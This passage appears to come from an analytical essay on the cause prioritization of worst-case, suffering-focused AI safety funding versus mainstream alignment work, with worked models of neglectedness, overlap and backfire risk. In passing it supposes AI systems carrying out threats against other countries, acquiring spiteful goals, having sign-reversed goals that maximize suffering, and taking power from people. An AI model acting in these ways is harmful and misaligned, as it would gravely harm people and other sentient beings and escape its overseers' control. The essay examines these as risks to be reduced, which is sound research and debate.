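An overlap of 1% removes two thirds of the advantage, and an overlap of about 50% removes all of it. The argument from neglectedness is therefore very sensitive to the amount of overlap, which nobody has measured.

The last column is for a donor who counts only severity and gives mainstream work no credit for making failure less likely. To this donor, a worst-case dollar is worth 1/(2 + 200*f*) and a mainstream dollar is worth *f* times as much, so the ratio is 1/*f*. The ratio would be the same whether worst-case work had $2 million or $200 million, because both kinds of dollar go towards the same problem and differ only in how well they target it. The funding gap between the fields therefore gives this donor no reason to prefer worst-case work, and the only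 reason left is that it is better targeted.

Total effort still matters when this donor looks beyond AI. With an overlap of 10%, the next worst-case dollar does one eleventh as much good as it would with no overlap, and that might be too little to compete with, say, preventing malaria. (A donor who cares only about suffering may not belong in the last column at all. If fewer failures would mean less suffering, that donor should give mainstream work credit for preventing them and use the third column.)

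The two parts of 400*f* may differ in practice. The first depends on the average overlap of everything mainstream researchers have done, and the second on the overlap of the next grant a donor might make. If the average overlap was 10% but the next grant would fund work with an overlap of 1%, the ratio would be 200/(2 + 20 + 2), or about 8.

MichaelStJules noted that overlap can also run the other way, since s-risk-focused work reduces extinction risk too. Accounting for this barely changes the ratio when the overlap is small, but with 50% overlap in both directions the ratio is about 1.2 instead of 1.0.

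A donor could instead leave overlap out of the budget and account for it in the tractability estimate. Doubling worst-case spending from $2 million to $4 million would then count as a full doubling of direct effort. But with an overlap of 10%, it would raise the effective total only from $22 million to $24 million. That is about an eighth of a doubling, so it would solve about 0.13% of the problem instead of 1%. Either method works if the donor applies it consistently. A donor would be wrong to count only the $2 million and still assume that doubling it would solve as much of the problem as doubling the mainstream budget.

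### Where the overlap is large and where it is small

Projects differ widely in how much they overlap with mainstream alignment work, and a single overall share hides this. Methods for interrupting an AI, inspecting its goals or catching a sign error before training begins are useful to nearly everyone. DiGiovanni's list of targeted ways to reduce s-risks includes better security inside AI laboratories and more coordination between them, which anyone afraid of losing control of an AI would also want.

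Bargaining between AIs is different, because an intent-aligned AI, meaning one that is trying to do what its overseers want, can still end up in a disastrous conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) examines this possibility. The AI could lack the skills needed to cooperate, or misunderstand which risks its overseers would accept in a dispute. Suppose two governments each have an obedient AI, and each AI threatens the other's country to win a concession. If each underestimates the other's resolve, the AIs may carry out their threats. Both governments would have preferred a compromise, so the conflict is costly in the Center's sense.

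Aligned AIs might be able to solve the problem of conflict between AIs for us, but perhaps not in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* explains that AIs could avoid some conflicts if they could make binding commitments and prove what they knew. However, early competition might make it risky to adopt the technology they would need to do this, and there may be fundamental limits to what one AI can prove to another. Binding commitments and shared information would also not be enough to prevent conflicts caused by poor coordination or a preference for fighting.

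One case provides some evidence that mainstream donors wouldn't have funded this work anyway. According to a participant in *Is AI safety still neglected?*, most of the money for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, came from an organization focused on s-risks. But the case doesn't show whether mainstream donors would have funded the foundation if that organization hadn't.

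Spiteful goals are harder to classify. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might acquire vengeful motives through selection pressures like those that produced them in humans. If its developers hadn't wanted this, the AI would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and mainstream methods might prevent it. But a mainstream researcher may regard a spiteful AI and one obsessed with paperclips as equally serious failures. A worst-case researcher would want to know which training conditions produce spite, and would accept a somewhat higher overall chance of failure if it made spiteful AI much rarer. Few people have a reason to study those conditions unless they care which kind of failure occurs.

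Alignment may contribute least of all where the owners' own values are the problem, as in Leighton and Veldran's example of factory farming.

These differences can matter more than the average. Suppose worst-case work consists of two equally important halves, each with $1 million a year, and mainstream work has an average overlap of 10%, all of it with the first half. The first half then has effective resources of $21 million, while the second still has $1 million. The next dollar does about 3 times as much good as a mainstream dollar if it is spent on the first half, and about 68 times as much if it is spent on the second. An average overlap of 10% gave a ratio of 4.8, which is too high for the first half and far too low for the second.

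This result depends on the assumption that progress in one half cannot substitute for progress in the other. If safe interruption made conflict between AIs unlikely, the second half would be less important than it looks. But if each half protected against dangers the other could not prevent, even a very large effort on the first would leave the second neglected.

### Redirecting researchers instead of adding money

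Gloor later took a position between these views. He considers reducing s-risks a separate task from alignment, but thinks alignment researchers may be the best people to do it. The first s-risk researchers came to the subject because of their moral views and generally hadn't specialized in how AI systems work. Many of the most promising projects require that knowledge. One is to discourage early AI systems from reasoning about distant superintelligences, because doing so could expose them to threats. Another is to prevent traits resembling human malevolence. A third is to design an AI so that a small error could not send it towards the worst outcomes, which is the idea behind Yudkowsky's proposal to withhold a full account of human values.

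Gloor does not think ordinary alignment work already does what worst-case work is meant to do. He argues that it makes some s-risks less likely and others more likely, and that AI companies would try to align their systems even if independent researchers stopped. He is unsure whether additional alignment work is good or bad on net, and expects its effect to be smaller than that of the best targeted measures. In terms of the model, he thinks the two kinds of work require many of the same skills but overlap little in their results. A researcher who has lost hope in alignment could still use those skills to make the likely failures less terrible.

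A donor could act on this without increasing total spending. If mainstream researchers spent 1% of their time on severity, and were as good at it as the existing specialists, they would contribute $2 million of work a year. With no other overlap, this would double the worst-case field while setting mainstream work back by about 1.4% of a doubling, so the gain would be about 69 times the loss. With an existing overlap of 10%, the gain would be about 8 times the loss. One participant in the EA Forum discussion wanted alignment researchers who took s-risks extremely seriously to spend over 10% of their time looking for ways their proposals could fail.

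These figures leave out what is lost by redirecting people. A researcher who switches subjects needs time to learn the new one and may be giving up unusually valuable alignment work. Gloor accepts that many will not switch, because of their motivation or the value of their other work, and he appeals mainly to researchers who already think about how AI might develop. Redirecting anyone may also require new money, for example to pay for workshops or a year away from other projects.

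He also concedes that it may be too early to design safeguards for AI systems whose workings nobody can yet predict. If so, alignment researchers would be well placed to notice when the work became practical, and until then a donor might need to do little more than pay a few of them to monitor for that change.

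## The view that low funding says little about returns

Even if a donor counts all the funding correctly, including overlap, and finds that worst-case work receives far less than mainstream work, the donor still has to decide what the gap means. If funders choose partly on merit, a small budget may be a sign of poor opportunities. This selection objection targets the argument's fifth premise, that weak work is not the reason funders have stayed away.

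### Funders who have already equalized returns

An EA Forum contributor developed the objection from an extreme case in which all other donors share your values, know everything you know and want their money to do as much good as possible. If the next dollar did more good in one cause than in another, they would move money towards it until the difference disappeared, as Oehlsen's funder did with malaria and childhood cancer. Marginal returns would then be equal across funded causes even if their budgets differed enormously, so you couldn't use a cause's budget to judge how much good your own dollar would do there. Causes with no money at all would be the worst choice, because the other donors would have funded them unless even the first dollar did less good there than elsewhere.

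At the opposite extreme, if donors picked causes at random, neglect would predict high returns as strongly as the running example assumes. Real donors fall somewhere in between, and the contributor concluded that returns usually rise with neglectedness, but more slowly than diminishing returns alone would imply. The link is weaker when other funders know more and share more of your values.

The contributor's model makes this precise. The good done in a cause is (*P* + *u*) × ln *r*, where *r* is the money other people have put in, *P* is the importance and tractability that a donor can see, and *u* is the part the donor can't see, which may be positive or negative. The slope of ln *r* is 1/*r*, so the next dollar is worth

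(*P* + *u*) ÷ *r*.

If the donor is a good judge, *u* averages zero over all causes, but not necessarily over the neglected ones. If better-informed funders avoid causes with hidden flaws, *u* will tend to be negative where budgets are small, and a donor who simply divides *P* by *r* will be too optimistic about small fields.

In the running example, *P* is 1 for both kinds of work. If mainstream work has no hidden flaws or merits, its next dollar is worth 1/200, while a worst-case dollar is worth (1 + *u*)/2. These are equal when *u* is −0.99, so hidden flaws would have to be severe enough to remove 99% of the apparent quality of worst-case work to close the gap. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that claiming so large a difference usually implies something unusual, such as one problem having no feasible plan of attack. Some sceptics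 think this is true of s-risks. Smaller flaws would be enough if other considerations had already narrowed the gap. With a 10% overlap, the donor's ratio is 4.8, and flaws that removed 79% of the quality of the specialists' projects would close the gap.

A donor will rarely know whether funders looked closely and found flaws or never looked. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that any flaws they found were just large enough to cancel the advantage. The expected ratio is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100, or about 50. Even if the donor is 90% sure that the funders had good reasons, it is about 11. But if overlap has already cut the ratio to 4.8, the same 90% confidence gives an expected ratio of only 1.4. The selection objection therefore has much more force against a moderate gap than against an enormous one.

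Averaging each factor before multiplying can also bias an estimate. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* points out that people usually treat the factors as uncorrelated, and that no general limit exists on how far this can bias the result. Suppose a donor thinks a field has received either $1 million or $10 million, with equal probability. If the true figure is $1 million, early funders probably found little to support, and doubling the money would solve only 0.2% of the problem. If it is $10 million, doubling would solve 1.8%. Averaging each factor separately gives a tractability of 1% and a neglectedness of 0.55 (the average of 1/1 and 1/10), which multiply to 0.55. The correct method multiplies within each case first, giving 0.2 and 0.18, for an average of 0.19. Averaging the factors separately therefore makes the estimate almost three times too high.

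### How hard funders have looked

All of this assumes that funders have examined the cause. One defender of neglectedness replied to the contributor that a cheap stock is usually cheap because many experts have studied it and don't think it's worth more, whereas a charity or research field may have little money simply because nobody has examined it. Few organizations study obscure causes in depth, so a donor who has spent a month on one may be among the world's best-informed people on it. The contributor accepted this for obscure causes but doubted that it applied to the many fairly mainstream causes on 80,000 Hours' list, such as climate change and nuclear security.

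Donors' record in other fields gives some support to defenders of neglectedness. One critic of the idea found that only 4 of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia appeared to focus on factory farming, which he thought most of his readers would consider the most important problem in the area. If donors gave according to merit as he judges it, far more of the charities on the list would work on factory farming.

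Worst-case AI safety is obscure, but most of its potential funders belong to a small community of people who already think about AI catastrophes and often know each other. They are much more likely to have heard of s-risks than the average donor is to have thought about battery cages. Still, a funder who has heard of the problem may dismiss it after one conversation, without assessing the projects. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* notes that a field can look more neglected to an outsider than it is because people have tried the approach before and abandoned it.

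### Looking for neglect that comes from values

The contributor's remedy is to look for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as other people caring less about the results than you do. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists this as a separate meaning of "neglected" from the one used in the formula.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) that if you care about some output *K* times more than society does, you should expect money spent on it to be *K* times more effective than money spent elsewhere, all else equal. If society spends sensibly by its own standards, it funds each cause until the next dollar is worth the same everywhere. You value this output *K* times as much, so by your standards the next dollar spent on it is worth *K* times as much as any other.

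This rule doesn't depend on the size of the budget. If the donor in the running example cares 5 times as much about the severity of AI disasters as other funders do, and those funders are competent, the ratio is 5. The rest of the hundredfold gap reflects those funders' judgment of the work. The contributor reached a similar result in the model. A difference in values affects how much money a cause receives but is not evidence about its hidden flaws, so any neglect a donor can predict from values alone raises expected returns at the full rate.

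It helps to think of the gap of 100 as a product. Suppose that funders' values account for a factor of 5, that inattention accounts for a factor of 4, and that the remaining factor of 5 comes from sound doubts about the work. The donor should divide 100 by the last of these, which leaves a ratio of 20. These particular numbers are invented, but the division shows why a donor needs to know the reasons for the neglect as well as its size. (It would be a mistake to multiply the 100 by *K* on top of this. The gap in funding is already the result of the difference in values.)

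Christiano's rule also has different implications for different donors. A donor with a suffering-focused view can point to a disagreement with mainstream funders about what matters. A classical utilitarian who shares those funders' values has a *K* of about 1, and must believe that the funders have made a mistake or failed to look into the work. Two donors could therefore agree about every budget and probability and still be right to draw different conclusions from the funding gap.

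### Why s-risk work gets so little money

The low funding of s-risk work has several plausible explanations, and more than one may be true. The evidence for each is mostly indirect.

| Possible reason | Evidence | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Funders give less weight to suffering | Gloor reports that the first s-risk researchers came to the subject because of their moral views | Preserves it for donors with those views |
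| The subject is unpleasant | Althaus and Gloor cite general psychology, but nothing about AI funders; Baumann finds the overall direction of bias unclear | Preserves it |
| Few people know the subject | Gloor's own institute had not looked closely at fail-safe measures before 2016 | Preserves it while the ignorance lasts |
| The worst outcomes seem improbable | 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction | Weakens it if the guess is sound |
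| Nobody knows what to do | 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities here than on its top problems; Gloor grants that some safeguards may be premature | Weakens it |
| Mainstream work seems to cover it | Byrnes thinks safety researchers who cared only about s-risks would do much the same technical work | Weakens it in proportion to the overlap |

The favorable explanations in the top half come largely from people who want the field to grow. The unfavorable ones can't be attributed to hostility. 80,000 Hours took s-risks seriously enough to write a profile of them, so it is a fair approximation of the informed observer the selection objection relies on. It does not fully share suffering-focused values, and it says that few people have studied the probabilities, so its lower ranking is only moderate evidence against the work. A funder with suffering-focused values would be a better test,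 because if it too struggled to find projects worth supporting, neither values nor squeamishness could explain the shortage.

Another EA Forum essay is about how long different kinds of neglect last. Its author attributes some neglect to a lack of empathy, such as for people far away, future generations and nonhuman minds, and some to poor reasoning about small or uncertain probabilities. The author expects the second kind to be less stable, because people have an incentive to reason well once a danger becomes visible. Climate change and AI, for example, attracted resources as the threats grew more real. S-risks are neglected for both reasons. If the danger is to everyone, a donor might do most good by funding early research and leaving later work to others. In the case that worried Baumann, where the only victims are animals or artificial minds, the donor might have to pay for the work indefinitely.

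The same author suggests that neglect can sustain itself. A scientist can spend a career failing to solve climate change and remain respectable, but would look foolish after spending it failing to solve an obscure problem. This leaves opportunities for people who don't mind looking foolish. Obscure problems also attract people who enjoy holding unusual views. One participant in a later discussion admitted that he had been too fond of worldviews in which he could have a lot of impact, and thought this had led him to spend too much time on exotic subjects. Donors who find the case for s-risk work exciting therefore have some reason to give that excitement less weight.

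### Where one field ends and another begins

Even when funders neglect a field for bad reasons, part of its apparent advantage may come from how narrowly it is defined. If mainstream alignment work, which receives $200 million a year, is divided into 100 equal parts of $2 million, perhaps one for each technique, each part is 100 times as neglected as the whole. But solving one part would solve only a hundredth of the problem, so each is also a hundredth as important. The product of the factors is unchanged, and the next dollar does as much good as it did before the division.

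Someone who forgot to reduce the importance would get absurd results. A critic of the framework imagined singling out one poor person who currently receives no aid and declaring that person a cause. The cause is completely neglected, so its score is infinite, yet helping this person does no more good than helping any other person in the same position. (In practice the first dollar in an empty field may be worth less than the second. The EA Forum's reference entry on neglectedness cites Saulius Šimčikas's argument that a cause can be too neglected, because starting work on something very new has set-up costs.)

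Treating worst-case work as a separate field can do more than this, because severity multiplies the probability of failure rather than being one part of it. Severity isn't a hundredth as important just because it gets a hundredth of the money, so the two problems can have equal importance in the running example. *ITN 201* separates problems in the same way for nuclear war. If nuclear risk as a whole gets a reasonable amount of money but nuclear winter is unusually neglected, a donor can treat limiting the harm of nuclear winter, given that a war has happened, as a separate problem.

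The donor must then measure the field's importance by how much of the problem it could solve. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that an approach may be able to solve only a small part of a problem even with unlimited money. Suppose that backup goals, surrogate goals and everything else specialists could develop would at best remove a tenth of the severity of AI disasters. The field's importance is then 0.1, and the ratio drops from 100 to 10. If specialists could remove only 1% of the severity, the ratio would be 1, and worst-case work would be no better to fund than one of the 100 arbitrary slices. Mainstream work is limited too, and *ITN 201* expresses doubt that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the danger from rogue AI close to zero. If mainstream work could at best halve the probability of failure, and worst-case work could at best remove a tenth of the severity,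 the ratio would be 20.

The post also describes a "cause-stuffing pump", which increases a field's importance on paper without changing the work. For example, a cause might begin as a plan to vaccinate 100 people and then expand to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody knows how to reach. The cause is now about 1,000 times as important and just as neglected. An analyst who believes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 will lower the tractability estimate by at most that factor. The wider cause therefore looks at least 10 times as good as the original, although the money would still go to the same 100 people.

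Worst-case AI safety is prone to this error because its scope is so easy to widen. A researcher might ask for money to study how an AI behaves after someone interrupts it, but describe the stakes as all the suffering that could ever occur in the galaxies AI might reach. *ITN 201* gives the suffering of nonhuman animals after AGI arrives as an example of a problem that is neglected and astronomical in scale, but over which people today may have very little influence. The remedy is to decide first what the money would pay for, and then count only the suffering that the work could plausibly affect.

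The same argument applies to other small areas. *ITN 201* mentions the allocation of resources in space, and the donor could add problems from the fringes of AI policy. Suppose there are ten such areas, including worst-case safety, each with $2 million a year and all equally important and tractable. All ten beat mainstream alignment work by a factor of 100, so neglect gives the donor no reason to choose worst-case work over the other nine. The donor would do best to divide the money among them. Giving $1 million to one area produces 0.585 of a doubling, while giving $100,000 to each of the ten produces about 0.07 of a doubling in each, or 0.70 in total, which is 20% more. To justify concentrating on worst-case work, the donor needs an argument about importance or tractability.

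### Estimating the next dollar directly

If neglect is such an unreliable guide, the donor might do better to skip it and ask what the next dollar would buy. A long critique of the three-factor framework on the EA Forum recommends doing this whenever possible. Its author notes that when the three factors are defined exactly and multiplied, their terms cancel to leave good done per dollar, so anyone who knew all three would already know the answer. The author prefers to define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. Existing funding is then one influence on tractability, along with others such as political opposition and the need for coordination. A donor would first compare problems by importance and funding, then judge whether the other influences were strong enough to reverse the order. This gives a rough ranking rather than a figure like 100.

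One of the author's examples comes from the economist Lant Pritchett. Suppose the world has employed 40,000 economists for 50 years at $150,000 each per year, for a total of $300 billion. China's change of economic strategy produced an estimated $14 trillion of additional output. If the economists' only effect was to raise the chance of that change by 4 percentage points, they generated an expected $560 billion, or about $1.87 for each dollar spent. A well-regarded programme of direct aid to poor households returned about $1.72. The comparison favours research and advocacy for growth over direct aid, and it does not depend on how many people already work on either.

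A donor can try something similar for worst-case work. At an illustrative $200,000 per researcher, a grant of $1 million would pay five people for a year. In the running example this grant is 0.585 of a doubling, so it should cut the severity of AI disasters by about 0.6%. The five researchers would achieve that in expectation if they had a 12% chance of finding something that cut severity by 5%. That seems very optimistic, but they could do much worse and still compete with mainstream work, where the same $1 million would cut the probability of failure by only about 0.007%. A 1 in 700 chance of finding something that good would match it, and a donor who guessed the chance was 1% would get a ratio of about 7.

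This method still relies on the guess that doubling mainstream work would solve 1% of its problem. If the true figure were 5%, the researchers would need a chance of about 1 in 140. A commenter on the critique said he would struggle to estimate directly what $1,000 would achieve in technical AI safety, and was more confident estimating the value of a solution, the effect of doubling the effort and current spending. The reply was that both methods require some idea of how much money it would take to solve the problem. This seems right, and nobody has a good idea of that for s-risks. The direct estimate is still worth making as a check, as *ITN 201* recommends, because a donor who can't describe what the additional researchers would do has little basis for saying that a doubling would solve 1% of the problem.

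Another critic disputes the idea that a problem has a "share solved". Some projects do little or no good until they are finished, such as a vaccine that doesn't yet work. A backup goal for an AI may be like this, since a backup that fails to take over at the right moment protects nobody. The value of working on such a project depends on whether the field will ever gather enough money and talent to finish it, and a tiny budget may be a sign that it won't. The critic also thinks that people's contributions vary so much that the match between a person and a problem can outweigh any effect of crowding. He adds that an entrepreneur would find it odd to avoid a market just because investors had put a lot of money into it.

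Others have complained that people now use "it's not neglected" as a reason to stop thinking. One noted that the world spends over $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy still found and funded protein design work that later won a Nobel Prize. A defender of neglectedness replied that every neglected field is part of a larger one that isn't, so a good grant within a crowded field proves little. The relevant question is whether anyone else would have funded that particular project. The two sides are closer than they sound, since both would have the donor look for neglected projects within mainstream alignment work before concluding that only worst-case work offers them.

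### Paying to find out

The defenders' other main reply is that early grants produce information. People may learn much more from the first serious study of an unusual topic than from spending the same money on another literature review of a topic that a charity evaluator has studied for years. They may learn, for instance, that the unusual topic isn't worth any more money. Gloor made the same case for exploring fail-safe measures, and the argument applies equally to a donor who can't tell whether the low funding reflects poor quality.

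The contributor who raised the selection objection wasn't sure that information is worth more in neglected fields. In a crowded field, many funders can act on a new finding. Evidence that a popular programme doesn't work could redirect a lot of money, whereas a discovery about backup goals might reach only a few donors.

The value of the information depends on how much money it could redirect. Suppose a $500,000 study has some chance of revealing worst-case projects 10 times as good as mainstream ones, and the donor will otherwise fund mainstream work. For a donor with $10 million, the study is worth funding if that chance is above about 0.6%. A donor with $600,000 would have only $100,000 left to act on the results, so the chance would have to be above about 56%. The smaller donor should probably leave the study to a richer one, unless other funders would act on the results.

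The study must also be able to tell good projects from bad ones, which worried another participant in the debate. Suppose that donors test 100 new ideas, of which 5 are good, using studies that correctly approve 80% of the good ideas and wrongly approve 10% of the bad ones. They will approve 4 good ideas and 9 or 10 bad ones, so about 70% of the ideas they fund will be bad. A second trial can catch most of these mistakes in global health programmes, but s-risk research has no trial to run, and an early grant may produce an interesting paper but little evidence about whether the work reduces anyone's suffering.

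## The view that extra work could do harm

Some projects could backfire and increase the harm that their funders hoped to reduce, which is worse than wasting a donor's money on a study that finds nothing useful. People who use the three-factor framework can easily miss this possibility, because they estimate tractability by asking how much of a problem a doubling of resources would solve, and few of them consider that the answer could be negative.

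Importance and neglectedness are never negative, so if tractability is negative, the product of the three is too. Neglectedness then counts against the work, because it multiplies the harm just as it would have multiplied a benefit.

### Adding backfire to the running example

Let *q* be the chance that worst-case work backfires, and assume for now that the harm would be as large as the benefit would otherwise have been. The work's expected value is then (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, times its value if success were certain. If *q* is 40%, this multiplier is 0.2, and the donor's ratio falls from 100 to 20.

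The harm could also be larger than the benefit. If it is *h* times as large, the multiplier becomes 1 − *q*(1 + *h*), which reaches zero when *q* is 1/(1 + *h*).

| Chance of backfire | Donor's ratio if harm equals benefit | Donor's ratio if harm is three times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 80 | 60 |
| 25% | 50 | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | −60 |
| 50% | 0 | −100 |
| 60% | −20 | −140 |

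A ratio of −20 means that the next worst-case dollar does 20 times as much harm as a mainstream dollar does good.

When harm and benefit are equal in size, a ratio of 100 stays above 1 even if harm is quite likely. If *q* were 49%, the ratio would still be 2. A smaller chance of harm can erase the advantage if other considerations have already reduced it. A 10% overlap with mainstream work lowered the ratio to 4.8, and it would drop to about 1 if the specialists' projects, but not the mainstream ones, also had a 40% chance of backfiring.

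### When partial success is worse than failure

As Gloor warned, a near miss could produce more suffering than an AI with no interest in humanlike beings. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik, who gave Gloor the central idea for his report, compares this danger to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. If nobody did any alignment research, developers would probably get something like a paperclip maximizer, and there would be almost no risk of a near miss. Perfect research would eliminate the risk. Between these extremes, the risk rises to a peak and then falls.

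For illustration, let *x* be the share of the alignment problem that researchers have solved, and let near-miss risk be proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Progress from 20% to 30% raises *x*(1 − *x*) from 0.16 to 0.21, while progress from 70% to 80% lowers it from 0.21 to 0.16. In this model, further progress does harm until half the problem is solved and helps after that, but nobody knows whether researchers have passed the peak in risk.

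The curve describes only near misses. Tomasik doesn't think it's obvious that near misses involve more suffering overall than other outcomes. An AI that had absorbed most human values might avoid causing the worst agonies, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximizer's goals would stop it from simulating creatures in unbearable pain. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what sentience is and so create far fewer sentient minds than a well-aligned one. He recommends that donors worried about near misses support research on avoiding them rather than simply try to increase or decrease the total amount of alignment work.

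Worst-case work could have the same problem if it gave an AI a concern about suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that tried to minimize suffering could therefore prevent at most that millionth, but if an error reversed its goal, it would create as much suffering as it could. The harm would be about a million times the benefit, so by the formula above, the goal would be harmful on balance if the chance of reversal were greater than about one in a million. Someone trying only to create more happiness doesn't face this imbalance, because the universe has little happiness to lose.

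Gloor's proposal to spread concern for all sentient beings could also do harm. If more people cared about insects and an AI then acquired human values with the sign reversed, the AI would have a reason to torment insects too.

Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic, and the result depends heavily on the size of the harm. Complete reversal is the most extreme error, and independent teams checking each other's work could make it much less likely. In his milder example, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds but builds them slightly wrong, so that many are depressed or anxious. The suffering would be terrible but far less concentrated, because nobody was trying to produce it. If the harm of an error were 1,000 times the benefit, the break-even chance of an error would be about 0.1% instead of one in a million. Tomasik has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more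 harm than good. He suspects that it is quite beneficial among people who can research these questions, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goals.

His essay also gives an example of good intentions backfiring that doesn't involve AI. Some Buddhists release captive animals as an act of mercy, and Buddhist organizations have ordered birds in bulk for this purpose. Hunters wait nearby to catch the freed birds and start the cycle again. The hunters would have no reason to trap birds for release if nobody cared about them.

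### Good aims and bad side effects

A donor can be right about what would help and still fund a project that makes things worse. DiGiovanni separates two tests in a short 2025 memo, *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*. An intervention is outcome-robust if moving its target in the intended direction would be good on balance. It is implementation-robust if it would move the target that way without side effects elsewhere that might outweigh the gain. The argument for an intervention should show that it passes both tests without depending on things that are unusually hard to estimate, including undiscovered ways it could backfire.

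AI safety work could fail the second test even if everyone agreed on its goal. DiGiovanni suggests that it might make AI companies complacent, which would make AI more likely to take power from people. It could also prevent a takeover, and humanity could then die in a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

Complacency can cancel out the benefit of safety research even when the research is sound. Suppose a company will accept a 5% chance of disaster and builds the most capable system it can within that limit. Researchers then find a way to halve the danger at every level of capability. The company responds by building a more capable system, which brings the chance of disaster back to 5%. If a disaster involving the new system would also be worse, the research has done harm.

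In another of DiGiovanni's examples, an intervention lowers the probability of a future run by a rogue AI by 11 percentage points. Ten of those points go to a benevolent future and one goes to a malevolent future. With illustrative values of 0 for the rogue future, 1 for the benevolent one and −5 for the malevolent one, the intervention gains 0.10 and loses 0.05 in expected value. If the malevolent future is instead worth −20, the loss is 0.20 and the intervention does more harm than good, although it is ten times as likely to produce the benevolent future as the malevolent one.

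Gloor similarly warned that researchers working on his own proposals must avoid speeding up AI development, both in general and in the designs that are hardest to control. He also suggested that they study reinforcement learners because those might fail worst. This is in tension with his warning, since a method for safely interrupting such a system would also make it more practical to deploy.

### Researchers who doubt their own interventions

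Gloor came to think that his institute had focused too much on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. AI safety covers so many activities that some are likely to help even if others do harm, so he recommended dividing the field up and looking for the helpful ones.

His institute's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, has applied the same doubt to particular projects. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center wants AI companies to make advanced AIs more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without them. Surrogate goals are one example. The Center has also studied when efforts to promote these changes might undermine them.

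The Center calls its broader work on this problem "strategic readiness". For 2026 it planned to look for ways its interventions could backfire, identify the conditions under which it could carry them out safely, and watch for developments that would show it was time to act. Much of this research is not public. There may be good reasons for that, but most donors have to take the Center's judgment of its own projects partly on trust.

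This work counts in the Center's favour, but it also shows how preliminary worst-case interventions are. If the people who know them best are still working out when they would be safe to use, a donor shouldn't assume that *q* is close to zero.

### Narrower projects and better information

Gloor's main answer is to choose narrow measures that nearly everyone would accept. A narrow project could be worth more than a broad one even if it achieved less. A broad project with a 40% chance of backfiring would have a ratio of 20. A narrow project that offered half the benefit but had only a 10% chance of backfiring would have a ratio of 100 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 40.

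But wide agreement helps mainly with outcome robustness. If people with very different values all want an AI's failure to cause less suffering, the goal is probably a good one, but their agreement is no evidence that a particular safeguard will achieve it. For example, everyone could approve of a backup goal that then replaced a good goal by mistake. Agreement does reduce one kind of side effect, since people are less likely to fight a measure they approve of.

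A donor can also pay for research into whether an intervention would help or harm. This is most useful when the answer could change the donor's decision. With *q* at 50%, funding the intervention immediately has an expected value of zero. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would approve a helpful intervention with probability 0.4 and a harmful one with probability 0.1, and acting on its advice would raise the ratio from 0 to 30. With *q* at 40%, the ratio would go from 20 to 40. (These figures leave out the cost of the study.)

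When no trial can be run, a study may be right much less often than that, and the harm might be irreversible by the time evidence appears. But researchers can find some errors by reasoning alone, as Tomasik did with reversed goals, and catching such an error before anyone builds the system takes little effort.

### Applying the same doubt to mainstream work

The calculation so far has treated mainstream alignment work as if it could not backfire. If each field has its own chance of doing harm, the donor's ratio is

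100 × (1 − 2*q*₁) ÷ (1 − 2*q*₂),

where *q*₁ is the chance for worst-case work and *q*₂ the chance for mainstream work, provided that both are below 50%. If both are 40%, the ratio is 100 again. If *q*₁ is 40% and *q*₂ is 45%, it rises to 200.

A donor with a suffering-focused view has good reason to set *q*₂ fairly high, because mainstream work faces the near-miss problem most directly. People without that view have also had doubts about AI grants. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention for its long-term benefits, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. He therefore funded mostly research and training. Byrnes replied that Muehlhauser worked mainly on governance, and that technical research is usually safer.

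If *q* is 45% in both fields, the ratio returns to 100, but a dollar in either field is worth only a tenth of what it would be if it were sure to help. That matters to a donor who could give the money to malaria prevention instead. And if worst-case work is more likely than not to do harm, equal risk in mainstream work is no reason to fund it, since the donor can decline to fund either.

### When nobody can estimate the chance of harm

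All of these calculations require a value for *q*, and DiGiovanni has argued elsewhere that there may be no reasonable value to use for effects on this scale. He holds that a person who prefers one action to another for its total effect on everyone needs some reason to think an ideal reasoner would give it the higher expected value. In his view, people understand the distant future too coarsely to have such a reason, and they are probably unaware of many considerations that matter. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

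In the running example, a donor might find any value of *q* between 30% and 70% defensible, so the ratio could be anywhere from 40 to −40. If the donor instead settled on exactly 50%, any small extra benefit would be enough to justify the grant. With the full range, an extra benefit of 1 only shifts the ratio to between 41 and −39, and the donor still can't tell whether the grant would help.

A common reply is that unknown considerations are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly. Discovering a new consideration should also change what we expect of those still undiscovered, and there is no obvious way to tell by how much.

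The EA Forum ran an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. One entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear how coarse a person's understanding can be before their best guess becomes untrustworthy. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, and he thinks attempts to do the most good for everyone fail it. The objection is reasonable against the claim that *no* such comparison is ever justified. It is a weaker defense of worst-case AI safety work, which involves superintelligence, unfamiliar minds and the distant future, because our understanding of these is probably too coarse under any reasonable threshold.

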